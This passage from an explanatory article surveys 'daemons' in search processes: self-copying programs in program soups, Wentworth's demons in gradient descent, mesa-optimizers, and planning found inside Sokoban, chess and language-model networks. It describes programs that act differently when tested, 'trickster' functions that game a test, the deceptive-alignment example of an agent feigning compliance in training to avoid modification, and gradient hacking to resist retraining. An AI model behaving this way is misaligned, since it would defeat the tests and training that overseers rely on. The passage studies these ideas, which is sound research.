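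Some programs used this difference to skip their copying code during tests, where copying would have taken 32 to 46 steps and been useless because the computer discarded the copy afterwards. In two of the programs that Cicala and colleagues analysed, the processor could read the same bytes in two ways. When the register was nonzero, it read them as a memory address and copied nothing. When the register was zero, the program jumped back to a slightly different starting point, from which the processor read them as a copying instruction.

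During tests, the program computes *n*² and makes no copies, except when the input happens to be zero. Random changes produced a branch that depended on the register, and selection kept it because it saved time. A replicator can therefore pass a test that does not reflect its behaviour elsewhere, without foresight or any representation of the test. This requires only a detectable difference between the test and normal operation, and selection that rewards responding to it.

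This case was harmless, since the designers wanted programs to save steps. The risk would be greater if the test were meant to find and remove replicators. A program that copied itself only outside the test would then have a large advantage, and the same kind of blind selection could produce it.

### Does the search need replicators?

The niches mattered a great deal for solving the harder tasks. When Cicala and colleagues gave the whole population the same polynomial, it solved only the simplest ones, even with partial credit for nearly right answers. With 32 niches and a little mixing between them, programs that had solved an easy polynomial could spread into a niche with a harder one and serve as a starting point there.

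A control experiment suggests that self-replication was not a useful part of this process. In the control, the computer overwrote the second program of each pair with an exact copy of the first and discarded anything that programs wrote during tests. The niches and tasks stayed the same. This version solved each quadratic polynomial in over 96% of runs on average, compared with roughly 50–60% in the original soup, and the cubic ones in 21–31% of runs, compared with 4–7%. Evolved replication did, however, lead to more varied routes to the same solution.

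The programs in the control contained no copying code, which would have been useless because the computer did the copying and the programs could not write on their neighbours. AlphaEvolve and similar systems resemble the control in that the system itself decides which programs to keep and build on. The Z80 soup shows that a search can produce replicators that interfere with it, but it does so in a design where nothing could spread without replicating. A team that only wanted the polynomials would have no reason to use that design.

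Copying by the host also has a weakness, as another soup shows. *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (Vimal, Mathis and colleagues, 2025) used a soup of small mathematical functions. The computer repeatedly applies one random function to another, adds the result to the soup and removes a random function to make room. The researchers added test functions to steer the soup towards useful functions. A test for addition might check whether a candidate turns 2 and 3 into 5. If it does, the test returns copies of the candidate. Otherwise, the test returns itself, so that it stays in the soup and can be applied again.

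Addition rarely arises in this soup, so the researchers had the test make many copies of a successful candidate, and 100 were enough to keep it from getting lost. But Vimal and colleagues warn that such strong amplification also favours "trickster functions", which pass the test without doing what it was meant to check, such as a function that always returns 5. Tricksters can multiply until they dominate the soup without containing any copying code because, like the exploits that spread through language-model searches, they rely on the host to copy them. Preventing programs from copying themselves therefore blocks one way unwanted code can spread, but not this one.

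### From replicator to daemon

A replicator is a daemon only if it is also an optimizer with a different aim from its host's. The BFF soup has no aim for a replicator to conflict with. The Z80 soup does have a standard of success, and the early replicators' spread worked against it, but they were not optimizers. A chain of load and push instructions copies its bytes into whatever lies next to it, including another copy of itself, without comparing possible actions or picking the one that leads to the most copies.

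A more sophisticated program isn't necessarily closer to being an optimizer. In an extended version of the experiment with 64 niches, a 32-byte program evolved that computes *n*⁶ + *n*² + *n* exactly by repeated multiplication. Some of its bytes serve both as instructions and as addresses that control where the program goes next. But the program follows a fixed procedure and has no alternatives to choose from. The programs that skip copying during tests don't choose either, because the register determines which of their two responses they give.

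A rudimentary optimizer in a soup might try several ways of overwriting its partner, check which worked, and use that one from then on. This would help if partners' defences varied too much for a fixed routine to handle. It would need memory and a way to compare results, which may be too much for 32 or 64 bytes. None of the self-copying programs that have arisen in these experiments does this kind of search. AlphaEvolve has produced programs that search, but they don't copy themselves.

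Natural selection did turn replicators into animals that plan, but it had billions of years and vastly more space than any of these soups. The soups provide little evidence about how much time or space is necessary. It might be easier for a replicator to gain the ability to plan by using intelligence that its host already has, as self-spreading text in chatbots may do. Tierra's parasites did something similar on a much smaller scale when they replicated with copying code they did not contain.

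## Gradient descent trapped by self-reinforcing hills

A program soup holds thousands of programs, so one that copies itself can crowd out the rest. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts a single candidate, and nothing in it copies itself. In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Demons in Imperfect Search* that a kind of selection can still happen among features of the landscape that the search crosses.

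Gradient descent starts from some setting of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. A formula called the loss measures how badly the network performs. The computer calculates how a slight change to each parameter would affect the loss, moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and repeats this many times. *Continuous Domains*, a textbook section, compares the method to walking downhill, always in the steepest direction. The walker can feel only the slope underfoot, so a deep drop nearby doesn't affect their route if there is a bump in front of it.

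### A second selection process

Wentworth pictures the search as a ball rolling down a hillside in a space of many dimensions. Random noise in its movement would normally carry it over small bumps eventually. But bumps also deflect the ball, and two bumps close together may push it in different directions. The ball then rolls beside whichever bump influenced it more. If this keeps happening, the ball tends to end up beside the features that control its path most effectively. Wentworth imagines bumps giving way to high, winding walls that keep the ball away from better routes and slow its descent to a crawl.

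This kind of secondary selection can only happen if the search is imperfect. A search with information about the whole landscape would go straight to the lowest point, regardless of the hills in between. The features that steer the ball now must also tend to keep steering it later. Wentworth thought that a surface of pure noise would not produce the effect, because a bump's influence at one spot would be unrelated to what the ball met next. The essay gives no mathematical account of which landscapes produce the effect, and Wentworth ends by asking for one.

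Wentworth calls the results "demons" and is agnostic about whether they have any intelligence. This is looser than the usual definition, which requires a daemon to be an optimizer, because a wall is not one. In a reply to a reader, Wentworth said the second optimizer is the process that selects the walls. Another reader objected that a self-reinforcing loop isn't an optimizer either. The objection seems right for the ball, but less so for Wentworth's examples from nature, where the second process is natural selection, which has produced animals that plan.

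### Enzymes and cheating genes

Metabolism is one of those examples. Chemical systems tend to settle into states with lower free energy, which is roughly the energy available to do work. Molecules get there through small random changes, so an energy barrier can keep them out of a lower state for a long time. Paper would release a lot of energy if it reacted with the oxygen around it, but a book can last for centuries unless someone lights it.

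Living cells control such barriers with enzymes, which lower the barriers to particular reactions so that a cell can release stored energy in reactions that keep it going. Wentworth suggests that this began when some chemicals happened to change barriers in ways that produced more copies of themselves. The selection that followed favoured storing free energy for later use, although the underlying chemistry tends to dissipate it.

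The other example is genes that bias their own inheritance. Normally a gene variant has a 50% chance of getting into each egg or sperm. Biologists call variants with a higher chance meiotic drivers, after meiosis, the process that makes eggs and sperm. *Genes did misalignment first* (Elmore, 2025) describes several. Some drivers combine a poison that kills nearby sperm with an antidote that protects sperm carrying the driver. In corn, structures called knobs improve a chromosome's chance of ending up in the egg rather than in one of the three small cells that leave no descendants.

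Such a gene can spread while harming every carrier. Suppose a driver gets into 90% of a carrier's offspring but reduces the number of offspring by 30%. While it is rare, it passes on 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 copies for every 0.5 that an ordinary gene passes on, so it becomes about a quarter more common each generation.

Wentworth mentions that a gene causing its carriers to have mostly sons could spread until the species died out. A reader doubted this because daughters become more valuable to their parents as females become rare. The reader then realized that the gene could spread if it was on the male sex chromosome, which only sons inherit, because having fewer daughters would not reduce the number of copies passed on.

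According to a review by Presgraves (2026), meiotic drive is more common and widespread than biologists used to think. Still, most genes have an even chance of being inherited in most of the sexual species that biologists have examined. Elmore attributes much of this to recombination, which shuffles parental chromosomes and separates genes from their former partners. A block of mouse genes that poisons rival sperm stays together despite recombination because part of the chromosome is inverted.

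Elmore sees no direct analogue of recombination in gradient descent. A reader suggested that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, might do a similar job by disrupting groups of parts that depend on one another. The reader added that dropout might also favour groups with built-in backups.

*Fruit of Preterition* (2026), an essay on conflict within organisms, offers a rough condition for when cheating can last. Suppose that a part of an organism gains a fitness advantage *s* by cheating and that the organism loses *r* times as much. Chance swamps any effect smaller than about one divided by the population size, so selection cannot act on it. Mild cheating can then evolve and persist if

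1/*N*(parts) ≤ *s* ≤ 1/(*r* × *N*(organisms)).

With a million competing parts, 10,000 organisms and *r* = 1, the advantage must lie between one in a million and one in 10,000. Strong drivers like the one in the calculation above can spread outside this range, because their advantage outweighs a harm large enough for selection to act on.

This is the sort of answer Wentworth wanted, but it applies to populations. The essay treats evolution as a metaphor for neural networks and leaves the networks' mathematics to later posts. Gradient descent has no pool of candidates to keep or discard, so the biological examples cannot show that anything similar happens when a network is trained this way.

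### The Tessellating Hills model

A writer using the name DaemonicSigil tried to produce the effect in gradient descent itself. The model, Tessellating Hills, minimizes this loss:

L(x) = −x0 + ε Σ xj · splotchj(x), where j runs from 1 to 16.

The ball's position x has 17 coordinates. The first term makes the loss fall steadily as x0 increases, so a rising x0 is real progress. Each splotch function is a pattern of hills and hollows made by adding five random waves, and it repeats every 2π in every direction. The coordinate xj multiplies pattern j and so sets its strength. The constant ε, set at 0.0025, keeps all the patterns weak near the start. If x7 goes from 0 to 20π, or about 63, the multiplier on pattern 7 goes from 0 to about 0.16. A negative x7 of the same size makes the pattern equally strong but swaps the hills and hollows.

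The landscape never changes, but its hills are taller in some places than in others, and the ball can move towards the taller ones if the ridges are slanted. A ridge at right angles to x0 only slows the ball down, but a slanted ridge also deflects it sideways. If the ridges of pattern 7 happen to deflect the ball so that x7 moves further from zero, the ball reaches an area where those ridges are taller and deflect it more.

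A cut-down version with one extra coordinate and a single slanted wave shows how fast this grows:

L = −x0 + εx1 sin(x0 − x1).

As the ball crosses the wave, one side of each hill pushes it towards higher x1 and the other side pushes it back. The two pushes would cancel if the ball spent the same time on both sides, but it moves more slowly on the side that slopes against it. That side pushes it towards higher x1, so x1 is slightly higher after each wave. While the hills are low, x1 rises by about (εx1)² for every unit that x0 gains.

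Doubling x1 therefore quadruples the drift. With ε = 0.0025, x1 takes about 4,000 units of x0 to grow from 20 to 40, but about 2,000 to grow from 40 to 80. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so a long period of slow growth can end suddenly. A wave that slants the other way pushes x1 down, which strengthens the pattern only if x1 is already negative. Rapid growth starts sooner in the full model because it has many more waves, most of them steeper.

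In DaemonicSigil's run, all coordinates start at zero. Each step moves the ball 0.2 units in the steepest direction and adds random noise of about the same length. The run has three phases:

- **Up to about step 2,500**, x0 rises steadily and the other coordinates wander. At 0.2 units per step, the ball travels about 500 units, past some 80 repeats of the patterns. Noise alone would typically move each of the other coordinates by only two or three units in that time, so the hills stay very low.
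- **From about 2,500 to 4,000**, a combination of patterns reinforces itself and the other coordinates run away from zero. The growth slows after about step 3,500.
- **From about 4,000**, the ball sits in a valley and x0 stops rising, probably for good.

One reader asked how x0 could ever stop, since the slope of −x0 is the same everywhere. It can stop because the patterns vary along x0 too, so a tall enough hill can rise more steeply than −x0 falls. In the cut-down version, x1 would have to exceed 400 for this to happen, but the full model has steeper waves, so a lower value is enough. The fixed step length probably matters too, because when the slopes in other directions become large, most of each step goes in those directions and little is left for x0.

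DaemonicSigil agreed with another reader that the model is contrived, because the formula guarantees that moving along xj strengthens pattern j. The model shows that gradient descent can get trapped this way in a simple setting, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens elsewhere. The Alignment Newsletter summarized both posts in March 2020 and also noted that the space needs a fairly specific shape for this to happen.

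### Feedback or selection?

It is also uncertain whether the model shows selection at all. One reader reran it with a single extra dimension and a larger ε of 0.10, and the ball still got trapped. A single pattern has no competitors, so feedback alone must be enough to trap the ball.

DaemonicSigil replied that some random landscapes did not trap the ball, and took this as a sign that selection still played a part. The reader examined one of these landscapes and found that its ridges ran exactly at right angles to x0, which probably becomes exponentially rarer as dimensions are added. In a longer run, progress still dropped sharply after about 15,000 steps. The reader suggested that the ball may just get stuck on the first slanted ridge it meets.

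The cut-down version makes this plausible, since a single slanted wave is enough for runaway growth. With 16 patterns there is probably some competition too, because those that drift faster begin runaway growth earlier and bend the ball's path before the others have grown. Running the same landscape many times with different noise could test this. If the same few patterns dominated nearly every time, that would suggest selection, whereas results that varied with the ball's early wandering would favour the simpler explanation. None of the published reruns made this comparison.

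Another reader wondered whether the trap would still occur in 10,000 dimensions, because a ball in a high-dimensional space can usually get around an obstacle. Someone later ran the model with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 steps. The ball appeared to be heading to a minimum, though the person who ran it was unsure whether other settings should have changed along with the number of dimensions. The result suggests that 1,000 dimensions are not enough to prevent the trap. But every dimension in that run had its own built-in pattern that grew stronger with distance, so the result is weak evidence about landscapes without that feature.

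### Is it just a local minimum?

Local minima, where a search for low points can get stuck, are a familiar problem, and several readers asked what Wentworth's idea added. Wentworth conceded that a twisting, walled path is not inherently different from a simple pit. The difference is in how the ball got there. An ordinary search falls into the first pit big enough to hold it. Under secondary selection, the obstacles that influence the ball more effectively systematically win out over the others.

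A reader of the Alignment Newsletter argued that local minima already undergo a kind of selection, because a search with a random starting point is more likely to end in a minimum that attracts searches from a large region. This is true, but the selection happens only once. The size of each region is fixed before the search begins, and the selected minimum does not improve during the search. Wentworth's process needs repeated selection, in which earlier results affect later ones.

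Peacocks' tails are an intermediate case. *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* (Kidd, 2022) considers how a preference for showy males can reinforce itself, without any agent directing it, until the tail puts its owner in danger from predators. Kidd attributes this to the path-dependence of local search, in which selection favours an easily acquired, apparently useful proxy so strongly that harmful traits come with it.

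Simulated annealing, a standard remedy for local minima, accepts some uphill steps, especially early on, so that the search can climb out of them. Wentworth expected any imperfect search to remain vulnerable, though different obstacles would work against different methods. Wentworth also pointed out that annealing is modelled on the same physical process as the metabolism example. That example shows that random jumps do not rule out the effect, though they may make it much rarer. Nobody seems to have tried annealing on Tessellating Hills.

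A more serious objection is that an algorithm can go back to a saved checkpoint, start again somewhere else or run several copies at once, so a trap can waste its computing time but cannot hold it forever. An organism cannot restart, and a parasite grows stronger on the food it takes from it. Another reader noticed the same gap, pointing out that nothing in the toy model corresponds to walls that draw energy from the ball to maintain themselves, as living cells draw on the free energy around them.

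Restarting only helps if someone notices the problem. In Tessellating Hills that would be easy, because x0 stops rising. In a real training run, progress slows towards the end anyway, and the team may not know how low the loss could have gone. A trap that slowed progress slightly, or that diverted the search towards a different but equally good solution, might never prompt anyone to restart.

### Real neural networks

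No one seems to have reported a trap of this kind in the training of a real neural network, or an experiment that looked for one, although people were still writing about Wentworth's essay in mid-2026. In 2025, a reader of Elmore's article could not recall a case either. Gradient descent generally works well in practice. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) says that training consistently finds solutions that carry over to new data, contrary to the older belief that bad local minima would prevent this.

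*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that one family of networks has no bad local minima under certain assumptions, for example that some setting of the network can fit the target exactly. Bad minima can appear when those assumptions are relaxed. Even without them, gradient descent cannot learn some of the targets in a reasonable time, so a stalled search isn't evidence of a demon.

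Other researchers have found landscape features that look like parts of Wentworth's story. In *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025), some training paths reach a loss of zero, while one drops quickly into a trench at a loss of about 0.25 and stays there because a barrier blocks the way to the solution. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes long channels in which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly, as the parameters drift towards infinity. These channels resemble Wentworth's narrow, nearly flat road. Neither paper describes a contest between obstacles, so ordinary geometry is enough to explain what they found.

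*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) provides better evidence for competition. It studies small networks that learn to add numbers on a cycle, like hours on a clock. At first, each neuron responds to a mixture of wave frequencies. A frequency grows faster the larger it already is and the better its phases are aligned, so one comes to dominate the neuron. If all frequencies start at the same size, the best-aligned one dominates.

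This is an example of self-reinforcing growth under gradient descent, with a clear winner. But the frequencies do not interfere with one another as they grow, and the winning frequencies help the network add. The example does not show a winner that gains influence while making the loss worse. Gradient descent would normally work against such a winner, because it changes every parameter in whatever direction reduces the loss. To persist, the winner would have to sit where every small change away from it increased the loss.

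Pope (2021), in *Meta learning to gradient hack*, showed that such positions exist by searching for a small network that would resist retraining and finding one. The search directly rewarded resistance, so the result does not show that ordinary training would produce such a network.

Reinforcement learning might be a more natural route. A language model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model trains on its own output. *Demons, Simulators and Gremlins* (2025) speculates that this could favour "gremlins", groups of circuits that steer the text towards words that will keep those same circuits active. Such circuits would have some influence over the data that shapes them, unlike a hill in a fixed landscape.

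The post calls its hypothesis "basically unfounded" but proposes a test. Researchers would add or remove one of a model's internal features at some point in a text, and measure whether the effect on that feature fades within a few words or persists much later. If models trained with reinforcement learning had more persistent features than other models, that would be weak evidence for gremlins, since keeping certain features active is also useful for working through a long problem. The post reports no results. One reader asked first for a calculation of whether reinforcement learning, starting from a model without gremlins, would ever favour a gremlin that kept itself active but slightly lowered expected reward.

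## Learned optimizers in trained neural networks

A mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer, is a trained network that does its own searching because this improved its scores in training. It is the solution that gradient descent finds, whereas Wentworth's demons are obstacles on the way to a solution. Hubinger and colleagues set out the theory in 2019, before anyone had found a clear example. Researchers have since found planning inside networks that play Sokoban and chess, and simpler signs of it in language models.

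### Two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. It scores networks by a base objective, such as the loss or, in reinforcement learning, the reward. A network that searches must also rank its options by some standard, which they call its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to produce good scores in training.

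After training, only the mesa-objective still affects what the network does. Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes where every door is red, and gets a reward for reaching a door. It earns the same reward whether its objective is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second objective will head for the furniture, as skilfully as it used to find doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network pseudo-aligned. They call the problem of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective inner alignment, and the problem of matching the base objective to what the programmers want outer alignment.

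These definitions depend on what happens inside the network. An observer can find an objective that fits the behaviour of anything, even a bottle cap, whose objective would be to behave like a bottle cap. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger said that a definition based on behaviour would make it hard to say how likely training is to produce an optimizer, because gradient descent selects on a model's internals.

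### When training favours a search

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when searching pays. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Let *P* be the number of bits that training supplies, and *N* the number of different situations the network will face, each of which needs its own policy. The network adds *x* bits in each situation by searching, and it costs *f*(*x*) bits of training to produce a network that can search that well. The rest of the training goes into tuning the network's responses and has to cover all *N* situations. The total for each situation is then

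(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*,

and training should favour the *x* that makes this largest.

For example, suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 20 bits of training. With ten situations, a network that only follows tuned rules gets 100 bits in each, while a network that puts all its training into search gets 50. With 100 situations, the first network gets only 10 bits in each, but the second still gets 50 because it can apply all its search to the situation it is in. Search gives more bits once there are more than 20 situations. This advantage is probably smaller in practice than in the model, since real situations overlap and a rule learned in one often helps in another.

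Search can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A general method for finding a path takes up less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. A training process biased toward simple networks might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it trained on only one maze.

On the other hand, searching takes time whenever the network runs. Many models in 2019 used far more computation in training than in operation, and Hubinger and colleagues thought it made sense for such models to do most of the optimization during training and then run on good heuristics. They expected a penalty on running time to discourage search and a penalty on the length of the learned algorithm to encourage it, and they conjectured that the smallest circuit for a task cannot be a mesa-optimizer (the subject of the next section). Gradient descent also has to build a search algorithm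 through small improvements, and half of one may be useless. Memory makes search easier to learn, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a search.

### Why the objective may differ

Training adjusts a network based on its outputs, so it cannot distinguish between objectives that lead to the same outputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a lamp that turns on ten seconds after a button is pressed, and at no other time. An agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can.

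Training may also find an objective that is a cause or an effect of the result it rewards. A cleaning robot might try to maximize the number of dusty floors it sweeps. This gets floors clean, but if the robot can scatter the dust again, it will do so to have more to sweep. Another robot might try to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors when that is the easiest way to collect dust, but it would vacuum up the soil from a potted plant if that were easier. The first robot resembles Christiano's upstream daemon and the second resembles his downstream daemon.

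A robot could even behave well because it is mistaken. If its objective is to minimize the amount of matter in existence, and it believes that cleaning destroys dirt, it will clean diligently. It will stop when it learns that cleaning only moves the dirt elsewhere.

The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a network does well in training to avoid being modified. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that will run five times in a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. The first two runs are training, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, training will change its objective to A. If it goes to B in the first run, it will therefore reach B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three.

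This strategy requires an objective that extends beyond the current run, some knowledge of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. The agent in the example has all three by assumption. Hubinger and colleagues did not know when training would produce such an objective, though they thought it most plausible where good performance requires planning across runs.

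### What the change of name left out

"Mesa-optimizer" has since become the usual term. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), which explained the idea to general readers, described a mesa-optimizer as an optimizer "one level down from you". Researchers who later looked for examples in neural networks also used the term.

The change from "daemon" to "mesa-optimizer" helped researchers, because they could examine a particular trained network and ask whether it searches. But it left the other kinds of daemon, such as parasitic by-products and simulated aliens, without a common name. The new term also doesn't imply conflict. A mesa-optimizer may have exactly the objective its designers wanted, whereas "daemon" drew attention to things that work against their host.

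### Planning in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied DRC, a recurrent network trained to play the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it no search procedure and no model of how moves change the board. But it has memory and is trained on hundreds of thousands of different levels, which are two of the conditions under which Hubinger and colleagues expected search to emerge.

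Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC with 1.29 million parameters. They then used probes, which are simple models trained to extract information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted which direction the agent would push each box, up to 50 steps in advance, with over 90% accuracy.

A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the internal activity to change the predicted direction. The box went the new way in 49% of cases. Edits often failed when the new direction would have got a box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

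Giving the network six extra steps to process the board before its first move also raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without these steps, it sometimes moves in circles before making a push it cannot undo, and its plan changes 60% faster while it circles.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined how these plans form. It counted an agent as planning only if the agent formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. The decoded plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, in many places at once. In one example, the network began planning an obvious route, dropped it because it was not feasible, and planned a longer one. Altering the plans inside the network changed what the agent did.

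But having a plan is not the same as searching. Taufeeque and colleagues defined a search in 2024 as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. They found a plan but, with low confidence, no search. A follow-up found something much closer to one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the researchers worked out a large part of the algorithm from the network's weights:

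- The network stores its plan in grids of numbers, each of which stands for a direction. A high number on a square means that a box there will move in that direction.
- Learned weights extend each path a square at a time, from the boxes and from the targets.
- Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
- Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

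Erasing what the 59 plan-carrying grids had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 grids cut it by 10.5%. The number of grids erased doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the plan-carrying grids still cut the success rate by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, and that this network is one. It builds candidate routes, discards bad ones and keeps the strongest, which seems close enough to the 2019 definition. It also ranks routes by a standard that differs slightly from the reward. The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, but the network's numbers along a path do not reflect the path's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route tends to connect box and target first. The researchers used this to make it take the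 longer of two routes.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network able to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one. Researchers can test this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a conventional search program. The network can also play alone, choosing each move in a single pass, and when it does, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

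In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) selected about 22,500 puzzles that a chess network solved and a weaker version did not. They looked inside the network for signs of the solution's third move, which the player makes after the opponent's reply. A probe identified that move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

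They also replaced the network's activity on that square with its activity from a slightly altered board. On average, this lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Excluding the first move's target and the altered square, the largest effect from any other square was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. So the network uses information about the future move to choose the present one.

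Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

The network does not always play the move its look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Some of these answers were immediate checkmates. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Look-ahead was working normally, and when the researchers steered the network away from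 its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

In Leela, look-ahead is one influence on the output, and a general bias toward cautious moves can override it. This complicates the theory, in which a mesa-optimizer's objective determines its behaviour. Finding a search inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

### Learning within a single input

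Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in their input without changing their parameters. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) interprets this as internal optimization. The experiments used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to predict artificial sequences. Training produced a second learning algorithm inside the network, which adjusts the network's predictions as new inputs arrive. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues suspect that transformers do well partly because their architecture favours this kind of process.

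A network can learn without changing its parameters. Suppose the task is to predict *y* from *x* with the rule *y* = *wx*. Starting from *w* = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives a *w* proportional to the sum of *xy* over the examples. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), that sum is 10, and with a step size of 0.2, *w* is 2. The rule then correctly predicts 6 for *x* = 3. A transformer can get the same result by multiplying the new *x* by each earlier *x*, using the products to weight the earlier *y* values, and multiplying the weighted sum by the step size. Its attention layers already do something very close to this.

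Such a network has an internal objective in the sense that it reduces its error on the examples it has been given. But it does not choose actions to bring about an outcome, and the fitted rule disappears when the input ends. Taufeeque and colleagues accept it as a form of mesa-optimization but do not consider it agentic.

### Planning in language models

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, but it may settle on a later word in advance. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count this as planning only if an internal representation both causes the later word and shapes the words before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it, not "a".

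They tested the Qwen-3 family of models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and found that this ability increases with size. They also found that the models that plan have internal features that represent the coming word and cause the model to write "an". The models had more difficulty with rhyming couplets. They often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

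*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It distinguishes forward planning, in which the model forms a representation of the rhyme when it reaches the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which that representation affects the words leading up to the rhyme. A model could plan forward but do little backward planning, which would fit Hanna and Ameisen's results on couplets.

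*Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds a stricter test for planning. If a poem's first line ends in "fright", a probe may be able to read the coming "night" from the model's activity at some position. That position counts as a causally active planning site only if replacing its activity with that from a poem with a different rhyme substantially redirects the model towards the other rhyme.

None of this is the kind of search found in the Sokoban network. A model could arrive at "night" by association with "fright", without comparing it to "light" or "sight". The models in these studies are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and if planning grows with size, the leading models probably do more of it. Models that write out their reasoning can also compare options in the text, where readers can see the comparison without a probe. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues considered it unresolved whether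 such models internally optimize for a goal.

### Running a search and having an aim

The Sokoban network runs something like a search, but its objective is to get boxes onto targets, which is what its training rewarded. It is a mesa-optimizer and at most a very mild daemon. Unlike the reward, its objective ignores path length, but this hardly matters in ordinary levels. To show that a network has an objective of its own, researchers would have to test it in situations where that objective and the training objective favor different actions, and find that it consistently pursues its own.

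A system can also pursue an aim without searching. In *Selection vs Control*, alignment researcher Abram Demski gives the example of a guided missile. The missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula, rather than comparing alternative courses the way a chess program compares moves.

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski applies this distinction to trained networks. Mesa-search means that a network runs an internal optimization algorithm, as in the standard definition of a mesa-optimizer. Mesa-control is broader and covers any learned strategy that effectively steers towards an objective, including thermostat-like rules and memorized tricks. Demski argues that equally effective systems are equally concerning, whatever algorithm they use.

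Demski also doubts that there is a clear boundary. Brute-force search is at one end of a range and a lookup table is at the other. In between are search with good heuristics, methods such as binary search that narrow down the answer, and calculus, which can produce the best option directly. The Sokoban network belongs somewhere in the middle, which may be why the same research group found no search in it in 2024 but found a mesa-optimizer in 2025.

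The definition of mesa-control may be too broad. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, pointed out that any highly competent policy would qualify. Demski responded by excluding completely short-sighted systems, such as one that answers each question well without regard to what happens afterwards, but was not sure how to define short-sightedness.

It is also unclear why a network would memorize good strategies for an objective it never trained on. Demski replies that networks compress what they learn, and a compressed strategy can generalize in the wrong direction. Demski also gives a reason to think an explicit goal matters more than search. A network without one might misbehave in a new situation, but there would be little reason to expect its next mistake to serve the same end. A network that represents its goal separately from its knowledge of the world can apply all of that knowledge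 to the wrong goal. Whether a network represents its goal separately seems a better test for daemons than whether it searches, but the test may be hard to apply to cases like the Sokoban network, where the plan and the network's valuation of it are the same numbers.

### Gradient hacking

Gradient hacking is the idea that a model might act to shape its own training. A model trying to keep its objective could, for instance, arrange to perform badly whenever that objective changed, so that gradient descent would preserve it. Pope's small network, described in the previous section, shows that parameters that resist retraining exist, but Pope had to search for them directly. There are good reasons to doubt that a model could reach such parameters by itself. Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters together, including those that carry out the scheme, and weakens any that increase the loss.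 The model would also need detailed knowledge of its own parameters and of how training changes them. A participant in the discussion of Demski's post added that deception probably has to be fairly competent before it helps the model. If a model were only slightly deceptive, or bad at deception, plenty of small changes would reduce the loss without making it more deceptive.

### How mesa-optimizers differ from other daemons

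A mesa-optimizer is the trained model that a search outputs, whereas most other daemons would be side effects of a search or parts of a computation. It is a daemon only if its objective differs from the one it was selected for. The table compares mesa-optimizers with the two other kinds introduced at the start. The by-products include possible forerunners of daemons, such as H59 and the self-copying programs.

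| | Mesa-optimizer | Parasitic by-product of a search | Agent inside a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
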